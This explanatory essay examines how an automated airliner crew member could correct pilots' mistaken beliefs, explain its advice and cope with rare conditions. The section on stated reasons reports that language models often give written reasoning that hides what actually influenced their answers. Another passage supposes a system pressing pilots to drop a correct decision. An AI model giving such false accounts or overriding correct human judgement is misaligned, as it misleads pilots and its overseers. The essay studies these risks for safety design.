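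But the system may not have to identify which belief the pilot holds. The message "alternate law" would correct only the first of these mistakes, while "nothing is preventing a stall" would correct both. The system could therefore look for a fact that corrects every likely mistake. If two likely mistakes required opposite corrections, it would have to ask the pilot a question first.

Alves and colleagues wrote in 2018 that much research had gone into giving people an awareness of their machines, but virtually none into giving machines an awareness of their human teammates' state. They also use "theory of mind" for a pilot's understanding of the system as a partner with its own view of events. Understanding in both directions would help. For example, a pilot who knows that the system cannot see outside the aircraft will know when to describe the view.

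### When the pilot is right

Rushby adds that sometimes the human is right and the system has to take advice. His example is Qantas flight 32. In November 2010, an engine on this Airbus A380 broke apart a few minutes after it left Singapore. Debris punctured the wing and cut wiring, and the aircraft's monitoring system presented the crew with a long series of faults and procedures, some of which called for moving fuel between tanks. The crew knew that fuel was leaking from the damaged wing and decided against further transfers. They returned to Singapore and landed, and all 469 people on board survived.

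An automated crew member that was sure of its own diagnosis might have treated that refusal as a mistake and tried to talk the pilots out of it. It should instead treat what the pilot reports as evidence. Suppose that its sensors put the chance of a leak at 5%, and that a pilot then reports seeing fuel stream from the wing. Suppose also that pilots would report this in 90% of real leaks and, by mistake, in 1% of cases without one. The chance of a leak becomes

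(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 83%

One credible observation should be enough to reverse the system's conclusion.

The captain of flight 855 was relying on an instrument that the system could compare with others, whereas the crew of flight 32 had seen damage that the aircraft's sensors did not fully register. A pilot's claim should therefore count for more when it rests on something outside the system's data. The system would have to know the source of the claim to apply this rule, so it should ask the pilot "What can you see?" before disputing the claim.

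The pilot and the system may also disagree about procedures rather than the aircraft. Alves and colleagues describe a pilot who has not heard about a change that the airline has already loaded into the system, and the opposite case, in which the pilot is more up to date. Neither has wrong information about the flight, and the system only needs to identify which version each is using. If the change is safety-related, the system may have to inform the pilot of the new instructions. Alves and colleagues leave open the harder question of whether it should otherwise accept the pilot's older version.

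Advice can be dishonest as well as mistaken. Alves and colleagues warn that people with bad intentions could use explanations to manipulate a system or override it improperly. A system that accepted every claim would be easy to mislead, so taking the pilot's input into account does not settle who has final authority.

### Modelling beliefs in logic

Engineers need a precise way to express the pilot's beliefs before they can model them. An appendix to the ARIAS report examines two. The first is "agent safety logic", by Seth Ahrenbach and Alwyn Goodloe. It uses K(P) for "the pilot knows P" and B(P) for "the pilot believes P". A pilot can know only true things, so K(P) implies P. A pilot can hold false beliefs, but can't believe both P and its opposite.

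Ahrenbach and Goodloe apply this to flight 855. Let P be "all the attitude indicators show a steep right bank". The argument runs as follows:

1. P is false, because only the captain's instrument showed a right bank. He therefore did not know P: ¬K(P).
2. The logic assumes that a rational pilot acts only if he believes he knows that the action is safe. He rolled left, so he believed that he knew P: B(K(P)).
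3. If he had known that he did not know P, he would also have believed it, which would contradict step 2. He therefore did not know that he did not know: ¬K(¬K(P)).

Logicians use the term "negative introspection" for the ability to know what you do not know. Ahrenbach and Goodloe attribute four accidents, including those of flights 855 and 447, to a lack of this ability, and they recommend improving it.

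Alves and colleagues reproduced the proofs in PVS, a verification program. The steps are valid, but the researchers found the result unconvincing because nothing in the logic connects P to rolling left. On any day other than Christmas, the proof would still work if P were "today is Christmas Day", and it would then show that the crash was due to the captain's ignorance of the date.

They also object to the choice of axioms. Standard logics of knowledge often include negative introspection as a rule, but Ahrenbach and Goodloe leave it out and then blame the accidents on its absence. Putting it back causes another problem. Their logic says that anyone who believes P also believes that he knows it. Combined with negative introspection, this gives

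B(P) → B(K(P)) → ¬K(¬K(P)) → K(P)

and, since only true things can be known, no pilot could ever hold a false belief.

Alves and colleagues prefer a simpler diagnosis of flight 855, in which the captain believed P but P was false. This diagnosis can be expressed in the same logic and is also more useful to a designer, because it identifies the belief that needs correcting. The original diagnosis does not fit two of the other accidents, Birgenair flight 301 and Aeroperú flight 603, in which the pilots knew that their instruments were faulty but could not fly safely without them.

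The second approach uses a model checker, a program that explores the sequences of events a model allows and looks for one that breaks a stated rule. Alves and colleagues built a deliberately simple version of flight 447 in a tool called SAL. One part of the model describes the aircraft and another the pilot, whose beliefs can differ from the aircraft's real state. A third part checks that the pilot's beliefs about stall protection do not contradict each other. They then asked whether the aircraft could stall while those beliefs were consistent. The model checker found a way in four steps:

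1. The pitot tubes block, the autopilot disconnects and the stall protection stops working.
2. The instruments disagree. The pilot notices that the autopilot is off but still believes that the protection is on.
3. The pilot pulls the stick back.
4. The aircraft stalls.

The result is expected, because Alves and colleagues wrote into the model that a pilot with these beliefs would pull back. The method would be more useful with a larger model, where nobody could foresee all the combinations. Engineers could also use it to test a remedy. They could add an announcement that the stall protection is off, then check whether any path to a stall remains, including paths where the pilot does not hear the announcement.

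Alves and colleagues describe both approaches as "very preliminary" and recommend neither adopting nor rejecting them. But they expect that analysing such aircraft, and possibly building their automated functions, will require explicit models of what pilots know and believe.

### What pilots did in experiments

Experiments with pilots have mostly studied the simpler question of how people use a machine's advice. The aim is usually calibrated trust, a term Alves and colleagues use for trust based on a pilot's experience of what the system can and cannot do. A pilot with calibrated trust relies on the system where it is reliable and checks it where it is not. Suppose a system is right 98% of the time in routine diversions but 60% of the time when a major airport closes. A pilot who treats it as 90% reliable in both cases trusts it slightly too little in the first and far too much in the second.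 A questionnaire about overall trust would not reveal either error.

Zhang and colleagues measured what pilots actually decided. Their 32 participants, all but two of them first officers, worked for four German airlines and flew alone in a desktop simulator of an Airbus A320. A tablet beside them listed nearby airports with their weather, runways and the fuel that would remain on arrival. Each pilot used one of four versions:

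- **Baseline.** The list only, available once an emergency began.
- **Recommendations.** In an emergency, the system ranked the airports and recommended up to three. Yellow and red highlights showed which criteria an airport barely met or failed.
- **Continuous support.** The highlights appeared throughout the flight, but the system never recommended an airport.
- **Both.** Highlights throughout the flight, and recommendations in an emergency.

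The system was a hand-tuned scoring formula, not machine learning. The experimenters told the pilots that it considered nothing beyond what the table showed.

Each pilot faced three situations: an engine failure after leaving Geneva, a passenger's heart attack over the Atlantic, and the closure of Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. For the closure, the system recommended diverting to Hanover. This looked sensible, but the system ignored traffic, and other flights bound for Hamburg would go there too. In the real event behind the scenario, Hanover had filled up. Zhang and colleagues used this scenario to test for overreliance, which they recorded when a pilot chose Hanover without considering the traffic.

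| | Baseline | Recommendations | Continuous support | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose Hanover without considering traffic | 1 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Average time saved after the engine failure, compared with baseline | – | 85 seconds | 99 seconds | 119 seconds |

Pilots made this mistake six times as often with highlighted recommendations as with the bare list. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.02), but Zhang and colleagues made three such comparisons, and a strict correction would raise the p-value to about 0.06. The smaller increases in the other two groups could easily be due to chance. It is still striking that most pilots who knew the system's limits and could see how each airport met its criteria accepted a poor recommendation.

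The highlights may have contributed. Berlin, the best alternative for many pilots, had a slightly wet runway, which the system marked in red. Pilots who saw the list without highlights noted the wet runway briefly or not at all. Many of those who saw the highlights agreed that it was unimportant but found the red hard to ignore. The red marking made a good airport look worse, even though every fact on the display was correct.

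After the engine failure, all three assisted groups decided faster than the baseline group, although the difference for recommendations alone was just short of statistical significance. In the medical emergency, pilots with both kinds of support were on average 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone. This difference was not significant either (p = 0.07), but it fits the advice by Alves and colleagues to keep the pilot informed throughout the flight. Many of these pilots had already chosen Casablanca for an urgent landing, so the recommendation only confirmed their plan. The benefit was smaller after the engine failure because handling the engine took several minutes, and the aircraft had flown farther by then.

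One pilot compared the ideal assistant to a good captain, who hides his preference until the first officer has spoken, so that the second opinion stays independent. A system could likewise wait until the pilot has chosen an airport before it shows its choice. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which such delays reduced overreliance but annoyed users. The delays would also use up time in an emergency.

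The experiment cannot isolate the effect of explanations, because no group received recommendations without highlights. It also did not give pilots a false belief about the aircraft for the system to correct.

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has compared explanations more directly, using the Intelligent Pilot Advisory System (IPAS), an experimental assistant that recommends options to the crew. *Operationalizing AI explainability using interpretability cues in the cockpit*, an early study with airline pilots, identified four requirements for the cues pilots need to interpret the system's output. Djartov reports in *Navigating Decisions in the Cockpit* that pilots found the system helpful and liked the structure it gave to their decisions, and that DLR planned studies with more participants. These opinions are weak evidence that the system improves decisions, since pilots may also like a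 system that misleads them.

Ternus (2026), in *Designing for Appropriate Trust in AI-Based Pilot Assistance*, compared two IPAS displays with different levels of transparency. The more transparent display did not necessarily increase trust, but it helped pilots judge whether their trust was appropriate. This is consistent with explanations improving calibration, but the finding concerns pilots' judgement of their own trust and does not show that they chose better airports.

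Other recent cockpit trials have focused mainly on workload and situational awareness. DLR's *Study on the Next Generation Intelligent Cockpit* (2025) tested an on-board "Virtual Co-Pilot" and a remote one with 14 pilots, and its project leader said both had great potential to reduce workload. In June and July 2025, DLR (2025) tested a display for teamwork between pilots and digital systems with 19 commercial pilots. That autumn, DLR (2025) tested AIR-DA, a digital assistant, with 21 commercial pilots to find out how it affects workload and situational awareness.

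Some of the benefit may come from the system collecting information, with or without an explanation. Paul, González Cabeza and Schmitz, in *Evaluation of an Alternate Airport Assistant Prototype*, argue that automatically providing the relevant facts after a failure can spare a lone pilot the work of gathering and combining them. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, 30 of the 32 pilots said the most valuable part of the system was the quick overview, which even the baseline version provided.

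On this evidence, explanations may help pilots judge how far to trust a system, but nobody has shown that they lead to better decisions in the cockpit. Testing Rushby's proposal would require a different experiment. Researchers could give pilots a false instrument reading, let them act on it, and compare a standard alert with a message chosen to correct the false belief. They would mainly measure how long the pilot takes to stop making the mistake. A second set of trials, in which the pilot is right and the system is wrong, would test whether the same messages can lead pilots to abandon correct beliefs.

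### What EASA asks for

EASA's guidance for Level 1 and Level 2 systems, updated in 2024, distinguishes the explanations that developers and investigators need from "operational explainability", which is for the person using the system. Developers should decide what explanation the user needs for each relevant output. Each explanation should be clear, with detail suited to the task and the user's expertise, and timing suited to the urgency of the situation. The user should be able to ask for more detail and see how reliable the output is.

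For the more advanced Level 2 systems, which share decisions with a person, the guidance calls for more than a neutral listener. The system should be able to detect poor decisions by the user when time is short, propose alternatives and argue for them, and act on the user's counterarguments. These abilities cover much of what flights 855 and 32 would have required, but the guidance is not binding, and it sets general objectives without specifying how often the system must succeed.

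### Whether a stated reason is the real one

In its guidance, EASA also asks developers to make sure that explanations are valid. Validity is a particular problem if a language model generates the explanations, because it can produce a fluent reason that had little to do with the decision.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. Models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, and the questions had nothing to do with flying, so the percentages may not apply to a future cockpit system. The results still show that a plausible chain of reasoning is weak evidence of how a model reached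 its answer.

A false reason could mislead a pilot even when the decision is sound. Suppose the system diverts to Berlin because of its long runway but tells the pilot it chose Berlin for the weather. If the weather there gets worse, the pilot may sensibly reject Berlin and pick an airport whose runway is too short for the aircraft to stop.

Designers can reduce this risk by generating the reason from the record of the decision instead of asking a language model to supply one afterwards. The highlights in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues came from the same criteria as the recommendations but did not show how much each criterion counted. Engineers can also test a stated reason by changing the factor it cites and rerunning the decision in a simulator. If the system attributes a diversion to crosswind but still diverts when the crosswind is removed, the crosswind was not the deciding factor.

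When the system is correcting a pilot's mistake, whether a stated fact is true matters more than whether the system relied on it. The captain of flight 855 needed to know that the standby instrument showed a left bank, even if the system had not used that instrument to reach its conclusion.

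## Handling rare conditions with little training data

An automated crew member can give a pilot a correct reason only if it has assessed the situation correctly. Correct assessment is hardest in rare conditions, because a learned system may have trained on few or no examples of them. Alves and colleagues warn that a system may perform badly on data unlike its training data and still rate its own performance as good.

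### Four kinds of rare condition

A rare but listed condition, such as pilot incapacitation, is one that designers know about and can prepare for. iHLS's *A Real Emergency Proves Autonomous Landing Isn't Sci-Fi Anymore* cites medical problems, lack of oxygen and sudden emergencies on board as causes of incapacitation, and Garmin built Autoland for this situation. Designers may have few real cases to learn from, but they can write a requirement, build a simulator scenario and test the response as often as they like.

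A new combination consists of known conditions that nobody has met together. If designers list 30 failures and kinds of bad weather, there are 435 possible pairs and 4,060 possible triples. A simulator run with five at once covers ten pairs and ten triples, so testers need at least 44 runs to cover every pair and 406 to cover every triple. Alves and colleagues mention a suggestion that counting combinations may suit learned components better than measuring how much code the tests exercise. The count leaves out the order and timing of the failures, which can matter as much.

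An out-of-distribution input differs from the data a system was trained on, but it may still look normal to a person. In the runway-centreline study, an ordinary afternoon shadow caused trouble because the designers had trained the network only on morning images.

An unknown unknown is a hazard that nobody has listed. Volcanic ash, which is now a listed hazard, was one in June 1982, when all four engines of a British Airways Boeing 747 stopped after it flew into ash near Java at night. Weather radar does not detect dry ash, and the crew did not know what was wrong. They glided out of the cloud, restarted the engines and landed at Jakarta. The usual restart drill worked even though the crew had not identified the cause.

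These differences affect how to read the accident record. The ice in the pitot tubes of Air France flight 447 was a listed condition with its own procedure, so designers of an automated crew member could program the response and test it. Aerospace America nevertheless describes the loss of the aircraft as an "edge case", and calls validating performance in such cases arguably the largest obstacle to giving AI complete control of a passenger aircraft.

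### The arithmetic of unseen situations

Philip Koopman, who works on the safety of robots and self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, uses "edge case" for something the designers did not think of. In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), he imagines a car that meets an unsafe surprise once in a million miles and a company that tests it for a billion miles. If there are 100 equally common kinds of surprise, the testers meet each kind about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, they meet only about 1% of them, and fixing those increases the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to only 1.01 million.

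The same calculation is worse for aircraft, because manufacturers can test for only about 10⁵ hours. If one kind of event occurs μ times per hour, the chance of meeting it at least once in *t* hours is

1 − e^(−μ*t*)

Here are two worlds in which a surprise of some kind occurs once in 1,000 flight hours:

| | 100 kinds, each once in 10⁵ hours | 100,000 kinds, each once in 10⁸ hours |
|---|---|---|
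| Events in 10⁵ test hours | about 100 | about 100 |
| Different kinds met | about 63 | about 100 |
| Share of kinds not met | 37% | 99.9% |
| Average time between surprises after fixing every kind met | about 2,700 hours | about 1,001 hours |

In the scenario with 100,000 kinds of surprise, testers would need 69 million hours to encounter half of them. The fleet would encounter about a million surprises in its billion-hour life. To keep fatal accidents from surprises to one in 10⁹ hours, the system could fatally mishandle no more than one surprise in a million, even though nearly every kind would be new to it.

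Nobody knows which world is closer to real flying. Koopman puts a question mark after "heavy tail", the term for a distribution in which very many rare kinds make up a large share of all events. The test record can provide some evidence. A method developed by I. J. Good and Alan Turing estimates the chance that the next event will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of events. In the world with 100 kinds, about 37 of the 100 test events would be the only one of their kind, so the estimate would be about 37%. With 100,000 kinds, almost all of the 100 events would be the only one of their kind, a sign that the tests have barely begun to cover the possibilities.

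The calculation may be too pessimistic because it assumes that each kind of event needs its own fix. A pilot can respond to a truck, a deer or a fallen ladder on the runway in the same way, by abandoning the landing. If 100,000 kinds of event call for only 50 responses, a system with those 50 responses could handle many events it has never encountered, provided it recognizes which response each one requires.

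Collecting more training data is a slow way to cover rare conditions. Alves and colleagues point out that airliners are safe enough for "1 in a billion" circumstances to matter, and they find it difficult to imagine a feasible training set with examples that rare. Even when the data include a few emergencies, a network may not learn to handle them, because training usually minimizes the average error. If ten of a million examples are emergencies, a network can get all ten wrong and still be 99.999% accurate. Designers can make each emergency count as much as 10,000 ordinary examples, but this gives the same extra weight to any peculiarity of those ten examples.

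### Three ways to program for the unforeseen

The three approaches that Alves and colleagues identify differ most in situations nobody planned for. One example is United Airlines flight 232, whose pilots lost all hydraulic power and steered with the engines.

A system built from explicit requirements would have rules for losing one or two hydraulic systems. If nobody had written a rule for losing all three, it might apply the closest existing rule and keep commanding control surfaces that could not move. Reviewers could at least read the rules beforehand and notice that one was missing.

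A network trained on pilots' behaviour would also produce a command, based on patterns it had learned from flights with working controls. It has no written rules that reviewers could check for the missing case, and the command might look just like a good one.

A system that plans from a model could do better. Suppose its model represents how extra thrust on the left engine turns the aircraft right. Once the system detects that the control surfaces no longer respond, it can search for another way to turn and find that it can use engine thrust, even if nobody wrote a procedure for this. But if its designers modelled thrust only as a way to change speed, the search will not find that solution. Alves and colleagues say that whether a plan is correct depends on whether the model is valid and complete. They consider it tractable to establish that a model is both, which seems optimistic for an aircraft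 with unknown damage.

Searching also takes time. With ten options at each of eight steps, there are 100 million possible plans, and checking them all at a million per second would take 100 seconds. That is more than twice as long as the crew of flight 447 had before the continuous stall warning began. A planner would therefore need to take a simple action, such as keeping the wings level, while it searched.

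*User Centered Design (VII)* (2021), a Chinese paper on cockpit design, argues that a system trained on data from many experienced pilots could, in theory, handle failures that designers did not foresee, and so make up for the limited knowledge of any one pilot. The argument has some merit, because a situation that no designer imagined may still have happened to some pilot. But if each kind of event occurs on average once in 10⁸ hours, recordings of 10⁸ hours would lack about 37% of the kinds and contain another 37% only once. The recordings would also include pilots' mistakes. For example, most crews who lost their airspeed data in events like flight 447 omitted the proper procedure, and a system that copied them would learn to omit it too.

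### An autopilot that learned from demonstrations

Haitham Baomar and Peter Bentley of University College London built the Intelligent Autopilot System, which flies by imitating a human pilot. *Autonomous flight cycles and extreme landings of airliners* (Baomar and Bentley, 2021) describes its latest version. A human pilot flies a simulated airliner in X-Plane with a joystick and throttle while the software records flight data and the pilot's actions, exchanging data with the simulator every tenth of a second. The software then trains 22 small neural networks to reproduce the actions, each responsible for one control or task, such as the flaps or the brakes. A separate program manages the flight.

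Baomar, who is not a pilot, gave the demonstrations for the earlier versions, and an experienced airline captain gave those for the 2021 version. Baomar and Bentley report that single demonstrations were enough to train the system to fly complete flights from one airport to another. They also say it landed in crosswinds, gusts and wind shear that modern autopilots and even experienced pilots could not handle.

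Their earlier papers cover the emergencies. In Flight Safety Australia's *Getting smart*, Baomar says the system learned to fly a simulated Boeing 777 through an engine failure or fire, and to make an emergency landing or turn back when necessary. He presents this as an answer to autopilots that "give up" and return control to the crew. Gaskell, a technology blogger, reports that an early prototype with ten networks could also fly aircraft it had not been trained on, but that a real product would need hundreds.

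Alves and colleagues reply that such systems learn only the emergency procedures they have seen. The extreme landings qualify this slightly, because they suggest that a network may also handle a more severe case of a familiar problem. For example, if a network has learned from a moderate crosswind how much rudder to apply as the nose drifts off the runway heading, the same relation may work in a stronger wind, until the rudder reaches its limit. That training would not teach the network what to do if the rudder jammed.

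The learning method supports the ARIAS objection. Baomar and Bentley's system uses supervised learning, which copies an expert's actions. They complain that a report Honeywell prepared for NASA wrongly described it as using inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer the goals behind those actions. If the rudder jammed, a system that had correctly inferred the goal "stay on the centreline" might look for another way to achieve it, but one that copies rudder movements has no goal to reason from.

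Baomar and Bentley argue that small separate networks avoid the "black box" problem, and that carefully chosen training patterns are guaranteed to eliminate unexpected behaviour. Small networks are easier to examine, but even if an engineer can calculate exactly what a network will do in an unfamiliar situation, it may be the wrong thing. The 22 networks also form 231 pairs, and one network's action changes the flight data that others receive, so testing each separately would not show how they behave together in, say, an engine failure during wind shear. All the reported flights took place in X-Plane, the simulator that also supplied the training data, so the results do not show how the system would cope with conditions that X-Plane represents badly.

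### Comparing new inputs with the training data

If a learned system can't handle every condition, it would help to detect the ones it can't handle. Alves and colleagues suggest learning a compact description of the training inputs, called an envelope, and checking in flight whether each new input falls inside it.

The shape of the envelope matters because a single box around all the training data can include conditions that no training flight covered. Suppose the training flights include level flight with the nose 2 to 3 degrees up, and descents at 1,500 to 2,000 feet per minute with the nose between level and 2 degrees down. A single box would run from 2 degrees nose-down to 3 degrees nose-up, and from no descent to 2,000 feet per minute. An aircraft sinking at 2,000 feet per minute with its nose 3 degrees up would be inside the box, although no training flight did this and the aircraft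 may be close to a stall. Separate boxes for level flight and descents would exclude this case.

Tiwari and colleagues, whose work Alves and colleagues describe, developed an algorithm that finds such "modes" automatically. The resulting envelope always encloses the whole training set, but nothing guarantees that it fits tightly, that the modes match those of the real aircraft or that the training set was good enough. Tiwari and colleagues originally developed the algorithm to detect false signals that attackers feed to sensors, and Alves and colleagues say that nobody had yet evaluated its use for checking machine learning in practice.

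Images need another method, because an envelope around millions of pixel values would be unwieldy. Jha, Rushby and Shankar (2020), in *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems*, describe using an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. After training on runway images, it should reconstruct other runway images well and unfamiliar images badly, so a large difference between the original and the reconstruction is a warning. They consider such checks prudent but say that changing a few pixels can often defeat them. They cite Carlini and Wagner, who easily bypassed ten methods for detecting deliberately manipulated images, though those attacks provide little evidence of how often the checks would miss unfamiliar images that nobody has manipulated.

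An alternative is to compare the flight with past accidents. Scientia's *Artificial Intelligence in the Cockpit* describes LISA, a system by Paul Robertson and his team that matches the overall situation with patterns from earlier accidents so that it can warn pilots before problems become critical. This could help when a known chain of events unfolds without setting off any individual alarm. A disaster without precedent would not match any pattern, but an envelope around normal flights might still identify it as unusual.

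Rushby adds a check for smooth change over time. If a vision system reports "stop sign" in three successive images, then "birdcage", then "stop sign" again, the birdcage is probably an error. On flight 447, the airspeed on the left display fell from about 275 knots to 60. Even if the drop had taken five seconds, the aircraft would have had to slow at more than twice the acceleration due to gravity, so software could reject the reading without any information about icing.

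The check cannot catch an error that persists from the first image to the last. It can also reject a real emergency, because emergencies are often abrupt. Software blanked the displays of American Airlines flight 903 because it treated a real roll rate as implausible.

### Prediction error as a measure of surprise

Jha and colleagues combine these ideas in what they call model-centred assurance. Their design keeps a model of the world and uses it to predict what the sensors should report next, whereas most perception systems interpret each new image and build a picture of the world from the results. It then compares the prediction with what the sensors actually report. A small prediction error leads to a small correction of the model, and a large one counts as a surprise.

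They compare this to a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining a prediction with a measurement:

new estimate = prediction + *K* × (measurement − prediction)

*K* lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the prediction is less certain than the measurement. If the model predicts 275 knots, the sensor reads 271 and both have a typical error of 5 knots, *K* is one half and the new estimate is 273. If the sensor instead reads 60 knots, the formula gives about 168, which is wrong whether or not the sensor has failed. The difference of 215 knots between prediction and reading is about 30 times what errors of this size would typically produce, so the system should investigate before it updates anything.

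A slower second level, which can reason with general knowledge, handles surprises. Jha and colleagues give the example of a car on a freeway that identifies a van ahead, then gets closer and detects a bicycle painted on its back. The second level can infer that the object is still a van because bicycles are not allowed on the freeway. It can respond to a surprise in three ways: adjust the sensors, adjust the model, or change something in the world, such as the vehicle's position. If one sensor's readings differ from the prediction, the system can ignore that sensor for a while. If the readings from every sensor of one type differ, the cause may be environmental, such as fog. If the readings from many different sensors differ, the world has probably changed in a way the model did not predict.

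This reasoning looks promising when applied to flight 447. The pitot readings became wrong while the gyroscopes and engine sensors still matched the model of an aircraft in steady cruise. The system could infer that something was affecting the pitot tubes and use the fallbacks described earlier until the readings recovered.

In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, detected a woman crossing the road 5.6 seconds before hitting and killing her. The system changed its classification of her several times between vehicle, bicycle and other or unknown object. With each change it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it never predicted her path correctly. A system that kept using those positions while her classification was uncertain could have predicted that she would cross in front of the car.

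The main weakness of relying on surprise to detect errors is that some errors produce none. Jha and colleagues imagine a car that cannot see red cars. Its model predicts no red cars, and its sensor readings match that prediction until it hits one. They would look for such systematic faults during development by comparing the system's model with the known contents of a simulated world over a few million miles, with some rain and fog. This should reveal that the system cannot see red cars, but it could easily miss a similar fault that occurs only in rare lighting.

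Slow sensor drift is another problem. If an airspeed reading drifts by a tenth of a knot every second and the model has no other source of speed, each prediction error is tiny and the model follows the drift. After five minutes, its estimate is about 30 knots wrong. *A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture* (2022) adds that ambiguity and novelty, as well as surprise, should trigger slower reasoning. A half-hidden taxiway sign that could show either of two letters is ambiguous even if the model predicted a sign there. *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) objects to measuring surprise only against a fixed model, because the system may change. An aircraft that gradually collects ice no longer flies as its model predicts, and the right response is to revise the model instead of treating the sensors as faulty.

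Jha and colleagues also let the second level add "ghosts", objects that might be present but hidden, such as a vehicle behind a truck. They argue that this can only make the model safer, because fewer actions then appear safe. That is reasonable for a car that can slow down, but a pilot short of fuel may have only two airports within reach, and a system that added a ghost at each would leave no acceptable option.

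### Missed detections, false alarms and the need for a safe action

Jha and colleagues call their paper purely conceptual and offer no case study, and the ARIAS report gives no error rates for its envelopes. Figures from image benchmarks would need careful conversion before they could be applied to flight. In a common laboratory test, researchers set a detector to accept 95% of familiar images and count how many unfamiliar ones it also accepts. The other 5% of familiar images trigger false alarms, so a camera system that checked one familiar image a second at that setting would raise about 180 false alarms an hour.

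Alves and colleagues suggest a target for a pervasive monitor of no more than one false alarm in 10,000 hours. To meet it, a detector checking once a second could wrongly reject only one familiar image in 36 million. Designers might require five successive rejections before raising an alarm. If the errors were independent, that would cut 180 false alarms an hour to about one in 900 hours. But successive images are nearly identical, so a detector that wrongly rejects one will often reject the next four too. Making the detector more tolerant would reduce false alarms, but it would also miss more images that really are unfamiliar.

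Errors also depend on the scene. Koopman shows an object detector missing a person standing next to a light pole, and describes defocus and haze as significant problems for such systems. A detector with a good average score could therefore perform much worse when, say, a maintenance worker is beside a runway light.

Even a perfect detector reports only that the situation is unfamiliar. Suppose that such situations occur once in 1,000 hours. The detector misses 1% of them, and one in ten of the missed ones ends in a crash. When it does raise an alarm, the fallback fails fatally once in 1,000 times. The risk per hour is

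0.001 × (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁶

or one crash in 500,000 hours. If the detector never missed anything, the figure would still be one in a million hours, a thousand times worse than the usual target. Beyond that point only a better fallback helps.

A good fallback is easiest to find when unfamiliar conditions affect only one function. If a camera image looks strange during an approach, the aircraft can climb away and use a radio landing aid that needs no camera. *MoDALAS* describes a framework of this general type, in which a system checks at runtime whether to trust its learned behaviour and adapts if it should not. When the aircraft itself behaves strangely, the prepared alternatives may depend on the same assumption that has failed, leaving only the uncertified options described earlier.

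### Searching for rare failures in simulation

Engineers can create rare events in tests instead of waiting for them to occur. Koopman describes tests that mix normal messages with exceptional ones while a separate program checks whether the robot breaks a safety rule. The exceptional messages may contain impossible numbers, stale data or clocks that run backwards. When testers sent one robot a joint angle of infinity, its joints spun dangerously. Such tests find programming faults that years of ordinary operation might not reveal, but they cover invalid data more than difficult situations.

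Adaptive stress testing is a method of searching for dangerous sequences of events. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues developed it and applied it to a prototype of ACAS X, the successor to the collision-avoidance system airliners use now. ACAS X tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The researchers searched for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

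A simulator normally makes random choices about how quickly each pilot responds, how the other aircraft moves and how large the sensor errors are. In adaptive stress testing, a search program makes these choices instead:

1. The program runs an encounter and chooses the disturbances at each step.
2. It scores the run more highly if the aircraft come closer together, and most highly if they nearly collide.
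3. It also scores the run more highly if the disturbances were likely ones.
4. It uses reinforcement learning to try variations on the promising runs.

The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its disturbances. A near-collision that needs three independent events, each with a chance of one in 100, has a probability of one in a million. Another that needs two independent events, each with a chance of one in 200, has a probability of one in 40,000, so the search should rank it higher. Random simulation would take an average of 40,000 runs to produce that second sequence once. The search can find it much sooner, and engineers can then examine what went wrong. A later version looks for encounters that one system handles and another does not, which helps show whether a new system has introduced a weakness.

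The search finds likely failures but does not measure how likely failure is overall. The most likely route to a collision might have a probability of one in 100,000, while 10,000 other routes have a probability of one in ten million each. Together, the other routes are 100 times as likely as that one. With a heavy tail like this, fixing the first few failures would barely reduce the risk. A search that finds no failures does not prove that none exist, because it may not have covered the conditions that cause them.

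The results also depend on the simulator. If its pilots always obey an instruction to climb, the search cannot find out what happens when one of them descends instead. Collision avoidance suits the method because a few numbers describe the aircraft's movements and the failure is easy to define. For an automated crew member, the simulator would also have to represent how a pilot misunderstands a warning or argues with the system, behavior that engineers understand much less well.

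### Using foundation models to recognize unusual scenes

Foundation models, which learn from very large collections of text and images, may help because people have written about far more emergencies than any set of flight recordings contains. A language model may have been trained on accounts of volcanic ash stopping engines even if no aircraft in its owner's fleet has encountered ash. It may also recognize an odd combination of familiar things. For example, an object detector labels a truck carrying traffic lights as a truck and some traffic lights, but a language model can infer that the lights are cargo and that drivers should ignore them.

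Language models are slow for use in flight. In 2024, Rohan Sinha, Marco Pavone and colleagues proposed a design with two stages. A fast stage turns a description of the scene into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares this list with those from normal operation. If the scene looks unusual, a slower language model assesses whether it is dangerous and selects a fallback. While the language model runs, the planner keeps the vehicle on a path from which every fallback is still possible.

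The design is intended for robots such as small drones and self-driving cars. In tests, the fast stage, even with a fairly small language model, detected anomalies better than large GPT models that reasoned through each scene in words. This is encouraging because a small model is easier to run on board.

An airliner has to start waiting for the slower model early enough to keep every fallback open. If the model needs five seconds, an aircraft approaching at 140 knots and descending at 700 feet per minute travels about 360 metres and loses 58 feet while it waits. If one fallback is to abandon the landing, the wait has to start at least 58 feet above the lowest height from which the aircraft can safely abandon it. If the aircraft is already too low to wait, the system would have to climb away at once or continue without the model's advice.

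The language model can also select the wrong fallback. In this design it selects only from fallbacks that engineers prepared, so it cannot order an arbitrary manoeuvre, but it could select a diversion when the aircraft needs to land immediately. It cannot help if none of the prepared fallbacks works.

Testing the model on famous accidents would prove little, because its training data probably includes the accident reports. If it recommends holding pitch and thrust when given a case of blocked pitot tubes over the Atlantic, it may be repeating published accounts of Air France flight 447. A more useful test would use emergencies that specialists invent and never publish, mixed with many harmless anomalies to measure false alarms.
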